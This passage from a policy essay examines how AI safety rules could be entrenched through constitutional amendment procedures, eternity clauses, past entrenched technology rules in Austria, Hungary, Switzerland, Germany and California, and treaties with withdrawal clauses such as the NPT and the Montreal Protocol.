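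| Consent of the states | Ratification by 38 of 50 states | Two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments (46 of 69) |
| Who can block | 34 senators or 146 representatives if all vote, or 13 states | 211 Bundestag members, or state governments with 24 votes |

Ratification explains much of the difference. Thirteen states can block an American amendment, and the 13 least populous had about 4% of the population in the 2020 census. In nearly all of them, a single chamber of the legislature can refuse consent. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned sex discrimination, passed Congress in 1972, but only 35 of the required 38 states had ratified it when the deadline expired ten years later. German amendments don't need approval from 16 separate state legislatures or a referendum. If the main parties agree, they can pass an amendment within days, because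 the same parties usually run the state governments.

Supporters of an amendment can also get around a blocking minority by voting before its members take their seats. In Germany's February 2025 election, the far-right AfD and the Left Party won 216 of the 630 seats in the next Bundestag, five more than they would together need to block a constitutional amendment. The parties that wanted to loosen the constitution's limit on public borrowing therefore held the vote in March, in the outgoing Bundestag, and won with 23 votes to spare. An AI rule with the same protection could be weakened or repealed in the same way.

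### Germany's eternity clause

The Weimar constitution let parliament change almost anything by a two-thirds vote. In March 1933 Hitler's government used that procedure to pass the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The vote was 444 to 94, with the communist deputies in prison, in hiding or shut out. West Germany's 1949 Basic Law bars any majority from amending certain principles.

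Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state, derives all state authority from the people and binds the government to the law. The clause doesn't list Articles 2 to 19, so Parliament could amend the article on press freedom, for example, as long as it left dignity and democracy intact.

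The Federal Constitutional Court enforces the clause. The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag can ask it to review an amendment, and individuals can complain that an amendment violates their rights. The court has never struck down an amendment for violating the clause, but the clause has influenced how it interprets amendments. In 1970 it upheld an amendment that let officials replace court review of secret wiretaps with review by a body that parliament appoints, though three of the eight judges dissented. In 2004 it upheld an amendment allowing the police to bug homes, but it read the amendment narrowly and rejected much of the statute implementing it.

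The clause therefore depends on a court that politicians can't easily take over. Until December 2024, much of the court's structure, including its number of judges and their 12-year terms, rested on an ordinary statute that a simple majority could change. Parliament then moved these provisions into the Basic Law. But it left the two-thirds requirement for electing judges in the statute, so a simple majority can still remove it.

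A court that strikes down an amendment overrules a supermajority that followed the required procedure. Yaniv Roznai defends this power in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017). He distinguishes the power to make a constitution, which belongs to the people, from the power to amend it, which the constitution gives to particular bodies. Those bodies hold their power in trust, so they may change the constitution but may not destroy its basic principles, because that would amount to making a new constitution without the people's authority. On this theory, some limits on amendment exist even if the constitution doesn't state them. India's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 1973, and it has struck down amendments even though India's constitution has no eternity clause.

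Roznai also thinks courts should defer more to an amendment process the more closely it resembles the people making a constitution. He would have them closely review an amendment that two chambers passed in a week, but give much less scrutiny to one that followed a long process with wide public debate and a referendum. Under his theory the people can always make a new constitution, so no eternity clause is truly eternal, but they may have to replace the whole document to change one sentence.

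Some eternity clauses do not protect themselves from amendment. Portugal's 1976 constitution listed collective ownership of the main means of production among its unamendable principles, but parliament amended the list in 1989. Roznai argues that courts should treat such clauses as implicitly unamendable, since otherwise a legislature could repeal the clause and then the rule it protects.

### Do harder procedures prevent change?

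Donald Lutz's *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994) is the best-known attempt to measure how hard constitutions are to amend. Lutz broke each country's procedure into steps, such as a two-thirds vote in one chamber or a referendum. He estimated how much each step reduces an amendment's chances from the record of the American states, which have amended their constitutions thousands of times under different procedures. A country's score is the sum of the estimates for its steps. The United States scored 5.10, among the highest, and Germany scored 1.60. Countries amended their constitutions less often when their scores were higher and more often when their constitutions were longer. The effect of length suggests that a detailed AI clause would need amending more often than a short one.

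The index treats a two-thirds vote as equally hard everywhere, even though two-thirds is easy to reach if one party holds 70% of the seats and very hard if two hostile parties hold half each. Weights taken from American states may also be a poor guide to a country with ten parties.

In their 2015 article *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton proposed that countries have an "amendment culture", a shared sense of how normal it is to change the constitution. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, and found that this predicted the current rate of amendment better than the formal procedure did. One possible reason is that a country's parties and habits carry over from one constitution to the next. Another is that countries choose their own procedures, so a country that expects to amend often may choose an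 easy one.

In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022), George Tsebelis argued that formal rules affect how often constitutions are amended. He looked at which institutions must agree to an amendment and how far apart their positions are likely to be. On his account, strict procedures make amendments rare, while under lenient procedures some countries amend often and others hardly ever do. Culture could matter too, since a lenient procedure leaves it much more room to influence how often a country amends.

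In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are flexible, when more groups take part in making them, and when the text is more detailed. They suggest that groups which have bargained over the details have more reason to defend the result. So detail may lead to more amendments but also help a constitution last longer.

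Amendment rates don't show how much entrenchment protects a single rule. A country can amend its constitution every year and never change its clause on AI, or leave the text alone while judges change what it means. Ginsburg and Melton's result is still a reason to expect less protection where frequent amendment is normal.

### Greece's proposed article on AI

Greece has come closest to putting a general rule on AI risk into its constitution. In the Associated Press (2026) translation, the proposed Article 5B begins, "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society". It also requires that risks be reduced and benefits realized. Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the government, called the changes a long-term guardrail.

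Under Article 110 of the Greek constitution, one parliament chooses which provisions may be revised, and the next one, after an election, decides their wording. The second parliament can't add provisions to the list, according to Newsbomb's *Η αβέβαιη έκβαση της αναθεώρησης*. At least 151 of the 300 members must support a proposal in each parliament, and at least 180 must support it in one of the two.

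Parliament voted on the AI article twice. On 27 July 2026, 161 members voted for it, 94 voted against and 39 answered "present", which works as an abstention. On 16 September, 161 voted for it, 95 voted against and 37 answered "present", according to Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). None of the government's 33 proposals reached 180 votes. In September they received between 158 and 161, according to Proto Thema's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*. The next parliament must therefore approve each one with 180 votes, and 121 members will be able to block it.

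Part of the opposition wanted this result. In Dnews' *Γ. Παπανδρέου*, George Papandreou, a former prime minister from the centre-left party PASOK, explains why his party answered "present" on articles it would like to change, including the one on AI. If those articles had won 180 votes now, a single governing party might have written their final wording alone with 151 votes in the next parliament. PASOK preferred that the final wording require broad agreement. If just 19 of the 37 members who answered "present" had voted yes, the next parliament's threshold would have been lower. Their abstentions are therefore weak evidence of how much opposition the AI article will face.

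Mareta (2026) reviewed the process in *Greece is revising its constitution* on 21 October, before the next election, which Fakti.bg expects in spring 2027. If the polls are right, no party will win a majority, and Newsbomb thinks an amendment may need support from three or more parties. Mareta objects to the revision as a whole, arguing that it writes the governing party's programme into the constitution, including a permanent balanced budget and an end to civil servants' job security. Parliament votes on each proposal separately, so members can accept the AI article and reject the rest.

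If the article passes, it will be harder to remove than the figure of 121 suggests. Greece's constitution forbids another revision for five years. After that, a repeal would have to go through the whole two-parliament procedure again. Defenders could stop it with 150 members in either parliament, or with 121 in both. Large enough majorities could still repeal the article eventually, since it would not be among the provisions that the constitution makes unamendable.

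The article would do much less to protect any particular AI law. It contains no tests, no agency and no definition of risk. If a later parliament repealed an audit requirement by simple majority, a challenger would have to persuade a court that the repeal left AI's risks unmitigated. A Greek court might agree, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, has long read the constitution's environmental article as barring planning changes that worsen residents' living conditions. If it read the AI article the same way, one broad sentence could entrench many ordinary statutes, and judges would decide which ones.

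### Minnesota's exception to free speech

*SF 4114* (Minnesota Legislature, 2026) would have added a sentence to the state constitution providing that the right to speak, write and publish "does not apply to artificial intelligence". It would have imposed no duty on AI companies. Bomboy (2026), in *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*, reports that the proposal's sponsor, Senator Erin Maye Quade, pointed to a lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide, in which Character.AI had claimed free-speech protection for its chatbot's output. A federal court rejected the claim, and the parties later settled.

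The amendment would have entrenched only a power to regulate AI. Legislators could still have passed strict AI laws, mild ones or none, and a later majority could have changed them by ordinary vote. Companies would have lost only one ground for challenging those laws in court. The amendment is therefore much easier to reconcile with democratic correctability than a constitutional ban on some kind of AI system.

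Kevin Frazier of the libertarian Cato Institute objected that state constitutions exist to give citizens additional liberties, and that this amendment would "entrench a fear of AI". He also called it a flagrant violation of the US Constitution. That goes too far, because a state that withdraws its own extra protection leaves the federal one in place. The state would violate the First Amendment only if it punished speech that the First Amendment protects. But the federal protection also means that the change would have achieved little, and Frazier expected that it would probably go unenforced. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argued more convincingly that people use AI to write and research, so an exception for AI could cover their speech too.

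The proposal never reached the voters. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Constitutional amendments* lists only one measure for the November 2026 ballot, about school funding. CBS News' *How is a state ballot measure created in Minnesota?* explains that simple majorities in both chambers can put an amendment on the ballot, but it then needs a majority of everyone who votes in the election. If 8% of voters leave the question blank, an amendment needs about 54% of the rest. The same rule protects a clause already in the constitution, because voters who leave the question blank count against removing it.

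### Chile's clause on brain activity

Chile has already tried a constitutional rule for a new technology. A 2021 amendment requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity, and requires the law to specially protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Parliament backed the idea unanimously in December 2020, according to *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, but a bill to define this information and set limits on companies has stalled.

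The courts have applied the clause without that bill. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought an Emotiv headset that records electrical activity in the brain, then sued the American company over its handling of his data. Chile's Supreme Court ruled for him in August 2023. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to make sure the device complied with the law, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights*.

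The ruling is mixed evidence for the value of the clause. The court also relied on existing laws and human rights agreements, and some of the scholars cited in *Neurorights* think that privacy and data protection law could have provided part of the protection without a new right. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* criticizes the judges for missing a chance to explain what protecting brain data requires. One man got his data deleted, but other companies still don't know exactly what they must do. A clause on AI risk could likewise give developers a constitutional duty without an agreed test of whether they had met it.

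The clause also became easier to repeal within a year of its adoption. When Chile adopted it, changing the constitution's chapter on rights required the votes of two-thirds of each chamber. In August 2022, Congress lowered the requirement for the whole constitution to four-sevenths. In the 155-member lower chamber, the number of members needed to block a change rose from 52 to 67. Supporters of an AI clause would therefore have to protect the amendment procedure too.

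### What could an AI eternity clause protect?

The strongest candidate for entrenchment is human control of government. A clause could forbid any amendment that gave an AI system final authority over laws, courts or the armed forces, which would protect the power of later majorities to correct everything else. A European Parliament committee has backed a related principle in a draft report, which calls for AI in EU institutions to stay under human supervision and not replace political responsibility, according to the Bulgarian outlet Таралеж's *ЕП*. Germany may not need a new clause, because an amendment letting a machine make laws would very probably conflict with the principle that state authority comes from the people.

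Even this clause would leave judges to decide hard cases, such as whether a minister who approves every recommendation of an AI system still holds final authority. Later citizens might also come to believe that some AI systems deserve political rights, and an eternity clause would stop them from granting those rights without replacing the constitution.

A duty to prevent AI catastrophes fits an eternity clause less well. The clause can stop a legislature from deleting the duty, but it can't make the legislature fulfil it. Unless a court stepped in, the legislature could repeal every law that carried out the duty. A government could also misuse the duty to justify monitoring all AI researchers, arguing that privacy should give way because the right to privacy can be amended and the duty to prevent catastrophe can't.

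A technical rule is the worst candidate for constitutional entrenchment. On Roznai's theory, an eternity clause protects the principles that give a constitution its identity, and a compute threshold is not one of them. Minnesota's legislators decided in 2026 not to protect even an ordinary number with a supermajority rule. They wanted to raise the maximum annual payout from the state's school fund from 2.5% to 4.5%, and some wanted to require a two-thirds vote for later changes. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Conference committee strikes agreement on proposed school funding constitutional amendment* reports that negotiators rejected the two-thirds requirement by 7 to 1. The text they sent to voters requires the state to preserve the fund's purchasing power and balance the needs of current and future beneficiaries, and it leaves the payout to ordinary law.

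Judges can also adapt a principle in ways they can't adapt a number. German courts have applied "human dignity" to wiretaps and hidden microphones without any change to the text, but no court could honestly read 10²⁶ as 10²⁴. If Article 79(3) protected a compute threshold that turned out to be wrong, Germans would have to adopt a new constitution to correct it.

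## What happened to technology and policy rules that were entrenched before?

Austria, Hungary, Switzerland and Germany have each written a rule about technology or public borrowing into their constitutions, and California's voters barred their legislature from weakening a privacy law. In all five places, technology or circumstances have since changed enough for people to question the rule or try to update it.

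### Austria's ban on nuclear power

In 1978 Austria had finished building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, but had not agreed on whether to switch it on. The government held a referendum on 5 November, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. According to Haus der Geschichte Österreich, this made members of the opposition People's Party campaign harder against the plant. About 50.5% of voters rejected it, a margin of some 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power by ordinary statute on 15 December, in a vote that Naturschutzbund's *40 Jahre Zwentendorf* describes as unanimous.

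Twenty-one years later, parliament gave the ban constitutional rank. The committee that drafted the law wrote in the Nationalrat's *Bericht und Antrag des Verfassungsausschusses* (1999) that the policy had broad public support and that abandoning it should take an equally broad majority. The lower house passed the law on 13 July, again unanimously, according to the debate record of the Nationalrat (1999). The vote satisfied McGinnis and Rappaport's condition that entrenching a law should take the same supermajority as repealing it. If all 183 members of the lower house vote, 62 can keep the ban in place.

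The law forbids plants that produce energy by nuclear fission but does not mention fusion, so a later parliament could allow a fusion plant by ordinary vote. The Green member Gabriela Moser complained about this omission during the debate. The law also does not restrict electricity imports, and the house voted down Moser's motion to reduce imports of nuclear power.

Climate change has since made low-carbon electricity more valuable, and several companies are developing small reactors. The European Commission announced a strategy to support them in March 2026. Austria's environment ministry (BMLUK) rejected the strategy in *Totschnig* (2026). It cited a study it had commissioned, which found that wide commercial use of small reactors in Europe was unrealistic before the 2040s. In April, every party in Austria's parliament voted against small reactors, according to 5min.at's *Österreich bekräftigt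 striktes „Nein“ zur Atomkraft*.

On 1 December 2026, Norbert Hofer, a former leader of the far-right Freedom Party, challenged the 1978 statute. He argued that it is based on the technical knowledge of the 1970s and should not block new thorium reactors, though he would keep the ban on conventional ones. Heute's *Mini-AKW in Österreich* reports that he is also a spokesman for Emerald Horizon, a company developing small reactors. His proposal could be a sensible technical correction or the kind of lobbying that entrenchment is supposed to resist. Changing the 1978 statute would not be enough to allow the reactors he wants, because they would still use fission, which the constitutional law also forbids.

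The unused plant cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1.02 billion, according to NPP Zwentendorf's *After the referendum*. But that loss resulted from the 1978 vote, not the constitutional law. It is hard to find any loss caused by the entrenchment itself, because no majority has wanted to build a reactor since. The Social Democrats' *SPÖ-Herr* (SPÖ-Parlamentsklub, 2026) cites an April 2026 poll in which 76% of Austrians were glad to have no nuclear plant.

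For the same reason, there is little evidence that the constitutional law saved the ban, which had already lasted 21 years as an ordinary statute. Switzerland's ban on new nuclear plants, which voters approved as an ordinary law in 2017, has had less support. The Swiss parliament voted to lift it on 18 June 2026 but left the final decision to voters, according to Grüner Klub im Parlament's *Hammer/Grüne zur Schweiz* (2026), which expresses regret at the vote. The two countries differ in public opinion as well as in the legal form of their bans, and opinion may explain most of the difference in outcome.

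### Hungary's farms without modified crops

Under Hungary's constitution, in force since January 2012, the state promotes health partly by keeping agriculture free of genetically modified organisms. The governing parties passed the constitution in April 2011 by 262 votes to 44, while much of the opposition boycotted the vote. The policy against modified crops had much wider support than the constitution. All five parties in parliament had agreed on it in 2006, according to the Hungarian government's *Domestic regulation*. In June 2012 parliament tightened the law on modified crops by 366 votes to none, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Hungary tightens rules limiting GMO crops* (2012).

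Since then, gene editing has made the definition harder to apply. Older modified crops usually carry genes from another species, but gene editing can make a small change to a plant's own DNA. In 2023 the European Commission proposed looser rules for plants made with the newer techniques. Hungary's government objected that this would take away each country's right to decide for itself (XpatLoop's *GMO Free Status Confirmed by Hungary* (2023)).

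By 2026 the Hungarian consensus had weakened. Tisza party members of the European Parliament voted for the new EU rules in June, which environmental groups called an "unexpected shift" in D&T's *NGOs Call on Gov't to Keep Agriculture GMO-Free* (2026). According to the groups in XpatLoop's *New EU Gene-Edited Food Rules Spark Hungarian NGO Opposition* (2026), the environment minister opposed the rules in September while the agriculture ministry took a different view. The groups wanted Hungary to challenge the rules in court, as Slovakia had decided to do, arguing that the EU regulation itself classifies the new plants as genetically modified and so Hungary's constitution should apply.

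Nobody has amended Hungary's clause, but EU legislators could make it largely irrelevant. The EU's court holds that EU law takes precedence over national law, including national constitutions. If the new EU rules leave no room for a national ban, farmers could grow gene-edited crops in Hungary even with the clause unchanged.

The clause has probably cost farmers little so far. Hungary Today lists only two modified crops that the EU had approved for growing, a maize and a potato, and the potato left the market after Hungary won a court case against it. The clause's survival is weak evidence for entrenchment, since Hungary's parliament has amended the constitution seventeen times. The latest amendment, in July 2026, prepares for a new constitution, according to CMS's *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution*, so the drafters will have to decide again whether to keep the farming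 clause.

### Switzerland's limit on embryos

In May 1992 about 74% of Swiss voters approved a constitutional article on reproductive medicine and gene technology. It banned surrogacy and changes to the genes of embryos. It also allowed doctors to create only as many embryos outside the body as they could implant at once, and a later statute set that number at three.

That limit became a problem as doctors learned to test embryos for serious inherited diseases before implanting them. If one parent carries a single copy of a gene that causes a dominant disease, each embryo has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. The chance that every embryo has inherited it is 12.5% with three embryos and about 0.02% with twelve. The statute banned the testing, but even if parliament had lifted the ban, the constitutional limit would have made the test much less useful.

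Parliament asked the government in 2005 for a law allowing the test, but the constitutional vote did not take place until 14 June 2015. The change won the support of 61.9% of voters and 18.5 of the 23 cantonal votes, according to Swissinfo and the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Decisions on constitutional amendments by the Swiss sovereign on June 14 2015*. The new wording lets doctors create as many embryos as the treatment requires. It allowed a statutory limit of twelve, according to BioEdge's *Swiss to vote on embryo regulation in June*.

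Opponents thought the revised statute was too broad and forced a second referendum. Swissinfo reported that 62.4% of voters approved the statute in June 2016, and it took effect in September 2017.

While they waited, couples travelled to countries such as Spain and Belgium to have their embryos tested. The limit didn't stop Swiss people from using the technology, but it made testing harder for couples who couldn't afford to travel. Voters corrected this technical limit and kept the constitutional bans on surrogacy and on changing an embryo's genes.

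Swiss constitutional amendments need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, but no supermajority. In this case the procedure was demanding mainly because it took time.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany's debt brake limits the federal government's yearly borrowing, adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35% of GDP, or about €15 billion in 2024. The Bundestag voted 418 to 109 in May 2009 to write the limit into the constitution, and the chamber of state governments agreed in June. A majority of all Bundestag members can suspend it in an emergency, and did so for each year from 2020 to 2023, first because of the pandemic and then because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

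The government looked for ways around the limit when it wanted to spend more on long-term needs. In January 2022, the governing coalition moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The Constitutional Court struck this down in November 2023, and budget disputes helped bring down the coalition a year later. The government had more success with an explicit exception. In June 2022, two-thirds majorities in both chambers amended the constitution to allow a €100 billion fund for the armed forces.

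A broader change followed in March 2025. Before the February election, the next chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had promised not to loosen the debt brake, as the Greens reminded him (DW, 2025). He then joined the Social Democrats in proposing to exempt defence spending above 1% of GDP from it and to borrow €500 billion for infrastructure. He took the proposal to the outgoing Bundestag because opponents could have blocked it in the new one.

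The amendment passed by 512 votes to 206. According to *German balanced budget amendment*, Merz's party and the Social Democrats supplied 398 votes, 91 short of the 489 they needed, and the Greens supplied 112. In exchange, the Greens obtained €100 billion for climate investment and got the goal of climate neutrality by 2045 into the constitution, though the law firm Oppenhoff (2025) considers that wording mostly declaratory.

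The second chamber approved the amendment 17 days after the party leaders announced it. The debt brake had lasted almost sixteen years by then, and 0.35% is still the federal limit for spending that isn't exempt. The amendment also allowed the states, which previously could not run a structural deficit, to run a combined one of up to 0.35%. If a constitution contained a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, politicians might likewise find it easier to agree on exemptions than on a better number.

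### California's one-way rule

A one-way amendment rule lets a legislature strengthen a law by ordinary vote but not weaken it. California's best-known example is Proposition 24, a privacy initiative that about 56% of voters approved in November 2020. Its sponsor, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart, had withdrawn an earlier privacy initiative in 2018 after the legislature agreed to pass a similar law. He sponsored Proposition 24 after watching businesses lobby to weaken that law in 2019.

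Section 25 of the measure, reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 25. Amendment*, allows a simple majority of each house to amend the law with the governor's signature, provided that amendments are "consistent with and further the purpose and intent" of the act. Because the act's central purpose is to protect consumers' privacy, a legislature that wants to remove a protection needs voters' approval.

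Under California's constitution, the legislature cannot amend a statute passed by voter initiative without returning to the voters, unless the measure permits it. Micheli, in *Vote requirements for the Legislature to amend voter-approved ballot measures*, finds that most measures that allow such amendments require more than a simple majority, usually two-thirds.

Legislators have used Section 25 to keep the law up to date. In 2024 they added data from the nervous system to the law's list of sensitive information and made clear that it covers personal information an AI system can reproduce. In 2025 they required web browsers to offer a setting that tells websites not to sell the user's data. Such bills typically include a declaration that they further the purposes of Proposition 24. These updates could continue for decades, since the legislature has amended California's 1974 Political Reform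 Act more than 200 times under a similar clause, according to SCOCAblog's *The Blattner doctrine*.

The courts do not appear to have ruled on Section 25 itself, but they have enforced similar clauses. Proposition 103, a 1988 measure on insurance prices, let the legislature amend it by a two-thirds vote to further its purposes. When legislators exempted one type of insurer from the measure's price controls, the state supreme court struck down the exemption in *Amwest v. Wilson* (1995). The court would have upheld any amendment that could reasonably be said to further the measure's purposes, but found that this one could not. SCOCAblog's *How California lives with two legislatures* describes the general approach as strict.

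Judges may find it harder to decide whether a mixed change strengthens a law. Privacy campaigners disagreed about Proposition 24 itself, and the California branches of the American Civil Liberties Union opposed it as too weak. It is also unclear whether a legislature that strengthened the law one year could undo its own addition the next. It could if judges compared the repeal with the text that voters approved. If they compared it with the law as it then stood, only the voters could remove any addition.

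The rule also binds only the legislature. The agency that enforces the law can soften its own regulations, as it did in 2025 when it cut back draft rules on automated decisions after objections from businesses and Governor Newsom.

An AI safety rule that lawmakers can tighten but not loosen by simple majority is risky because they may later need to loosen it. If a constitution set a compute threshold, for example, a simple majority could extend the rule to more models but could not exempt harmless ones. The harm from a mistake would depend on how easily the legislature could ask voters to approve a change.

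### The AI measures proposed for 2026

California nearly had two competing AI safety initiatives on chatbots and children on its 2026 ballot, one from OpenAI and one from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned some AI systems for children. Under the terms of both, the measure with more votes would have prevailed.

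On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals. The combined measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence, and submit to independent safety audits, according to Common Sense Media (2026). CalMatters calls it a constitutional amendment, while Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* says it would have amended state law. The difference matters because the legislature cannot change the state constitution without voter approval, while an initiative statute may allow the legislature to amend it.

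Two critics of the measure said in a statement published by Fairplay (2026) that OpenAI had decided by 12 February not to go ahead with it. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) and others were still asking the company to withdraw it fully. EPIC objected that the measure would lock in protections that were too narrow, limit families' ability to sue, and set a precedent for companies to write the rules that govern them. Those critics wanted strong AI rules, and they opposed this measure partly because it would have been hard to improve.

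### Survival, correction and evasion

| Rule | Vote that entrenched it | What changed | Corrected? | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian nuclear ban | Unanimous, 1999 | Climate change, small reactors | No | 27 years so far | Little visible; the unused plant was lost in 1978 |
| Hungarian farming clause | 262–44, 2011 | Gene editing | No, but EU rules may bypass it | Almost 15 years so far | Few crops forgone |
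| Swiss embryo limit | About 74% of voters, 1992 | Embryo testing | Yes, in 2015 | 23 years | Couples went abroad or without the test |
| German debt brake | 418–109, 2009 | Pandemic, war in Ukraine | Partly, in 2022 and 2025 | 13 to 16 years | Budget manoeuvres, concessions to the Greens |
| Californian privacy law | About 56% of voters, 2020 | AI, devices that read brain activity | Strengthened only | Under 4 years | Relief from excessive rules needs a public vote |

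These five cases can't show how much entrenchment lowers the risk of repeal. They are a small selection of well-documented rules, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same rules if they had been ordinary statutes.

The two national rules that survived unchanged had support from nearly every party, and keeping them required little sacrifice. Austria could buy electricity from its neighbours, and Hungarian farmers had few genetically modified crops to give up. Such rules would probably have lasted without special protection. A supermajority requirement faces a harder test when more than half of legislators, but fewer than two-thirds, want repeal, and this has not clearly happened in either country.

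Correction was easier where reformers could change a technical detail and keep the wider principle. Swiss voters could relax the embryo limit without voting for surrogacy. Reformers also benefited from the experience of other countries, which already used the test. A government considering whether to lift a ban on a dangerous AI capability could likewise learn from a country that allowed it, though in the worst case a resulting catastrophe would harm both countries.

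People evaded rules that were burdensome to obey and hard to change. German politicians had strong reasons to borrow and often lacked the votes for an open amendment, so they moved money between funds. Swiss couples could avoid their country's rule by crossing a border. AI developers could do the same by training models in another country, and they would have far more money at stake.

None of the five rules concerned a technology that changes as fast as AI. Switzerland took ten years to go from parliament's request to the constitutional vote. A compute threshold could be badly out of date well before a process that slow finished.

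## Can a treaty keep a safety rule in force?

Swiss couples could get around their country's limit on embryos because Spain and Belgium had never agreed to it. A treaty commits several governments to the same rule, so it leaves AI developers with fewer places to move their training. It also protects the rule at home, because a government can't cancel a promise to other governments by changing its own law.

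Suppose the United States and twenty other countries agree to ban training above a compute threshold, and Congress passes a statute to enforce the ban. A later Congress repeals the statute. American courts would follow the repeal, since in US law a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, and developers could train larger models without fear of prosecution. But the United States would still be obliged to the other twenty countries to maintain the ban, and under international law it could not use its own legislation as an excuse. The others could respond with sanctions or stop selling it chip-making equipment. To end the obligation lawfully, the United States would have to negotiate a change or leave the treaty. How well a treaty protects a rule therefore depends largely on how easily a government can leave.

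### Leaving on three months' notice

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets a country withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The country must give three months' notice and explain the events. Each country judges for itself whether the events are extraordinary, so the condition rules out very little.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that many members don't recognize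 the withdrawal, and that no other country has used the withdrawal clause, though the treaty has about 190 members. But most of those countries probably never wanted a bomb badly enough to leave, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, arguing that the treaty kept the country from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never entered into force. But the two governments had signed another arms treaty weeks before the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, so it did fairly little diplomatic damage. An AI treaty would likewise ask the leading countries to give up a possible military advantage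 that they might later want back.

A notice period gives other members time to react, but it doesn't necessarily prevent a race. If one country gives notice, its rivals can give theirs the next day, and all of them will be out of the treaty at about the same time. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. With a longer period, members might still be waiting to leave when an outsider finished building a data centre.

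Negotiators can also omit the withdrawal clause. A country generally can't withdraw from such a treaty unless the other members consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, let a member end it with two years' notice, but not before the last day of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on the first possible date. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, but expects more violations from governments that feel trapped.

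### Can Congress stop a president from leaving?

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. It doesn't mention how to end one, and presidents have claimed the power to do so. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, several senators sued. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), but no majority agreed on a reason. Thirty-two members of the House sued over the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and a federal judge dismissed that case too.

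Congress has tried to limit the president's power to leave treaties. A 2019 law required the government to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether a court would enforce this law against a president who left anyway.

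McGinnis and Rappaport worried about laws that are easier to pass than to repeal. An American treaty may have the opposite problem, since joining requires the votes of up to 67 senators, while a president may be able to withdraw alone. The Paris climate agreement was even less stable, because President Barack Obama joined it without a Senate vote. The United States has since left, rejoined and left again.

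An American safety rule would therefore be better protected if Congress also wrote it into a statute. A president who left the treaty would still have to enforce the statute, and repealing the statute would put the country in breach of the treaty. Other countries give legislatures more control over withdrawal. In 2017 Britain's Supreme Court held that ministers needed an act of Parliament to give notice of leaving the European Union.

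### Limits that bind countries which voted against them

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can change the limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty. This is called an adjustment, and it works as follows:

1. Expert panels review the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years.
2. A member proposes a change, and the protocol's secretariat sends it to all members at least six months before they meet.
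3. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as it has the support of a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
4. The UN, which keeps the treaty's records, notifies every member. Six months later, unless the decision sets another date, the change binds all of them, including those that voted against it.

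The original protocol required only a 50% cut in CFCs, the most important chemicals, by 1998. In 1990, members used adjustments to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they used them to move the date for developed countries forward to 1996. They appear never to have needed a vote, though the possibility of one may have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise.

A country that dislikes an adjustment can leave the protocol by giving one year's notice. Even if it gave notice on the day the UN announced the adjustment, the new limit would bind it for about six months. It would also face a ban on trading the controlled chemicals with members.

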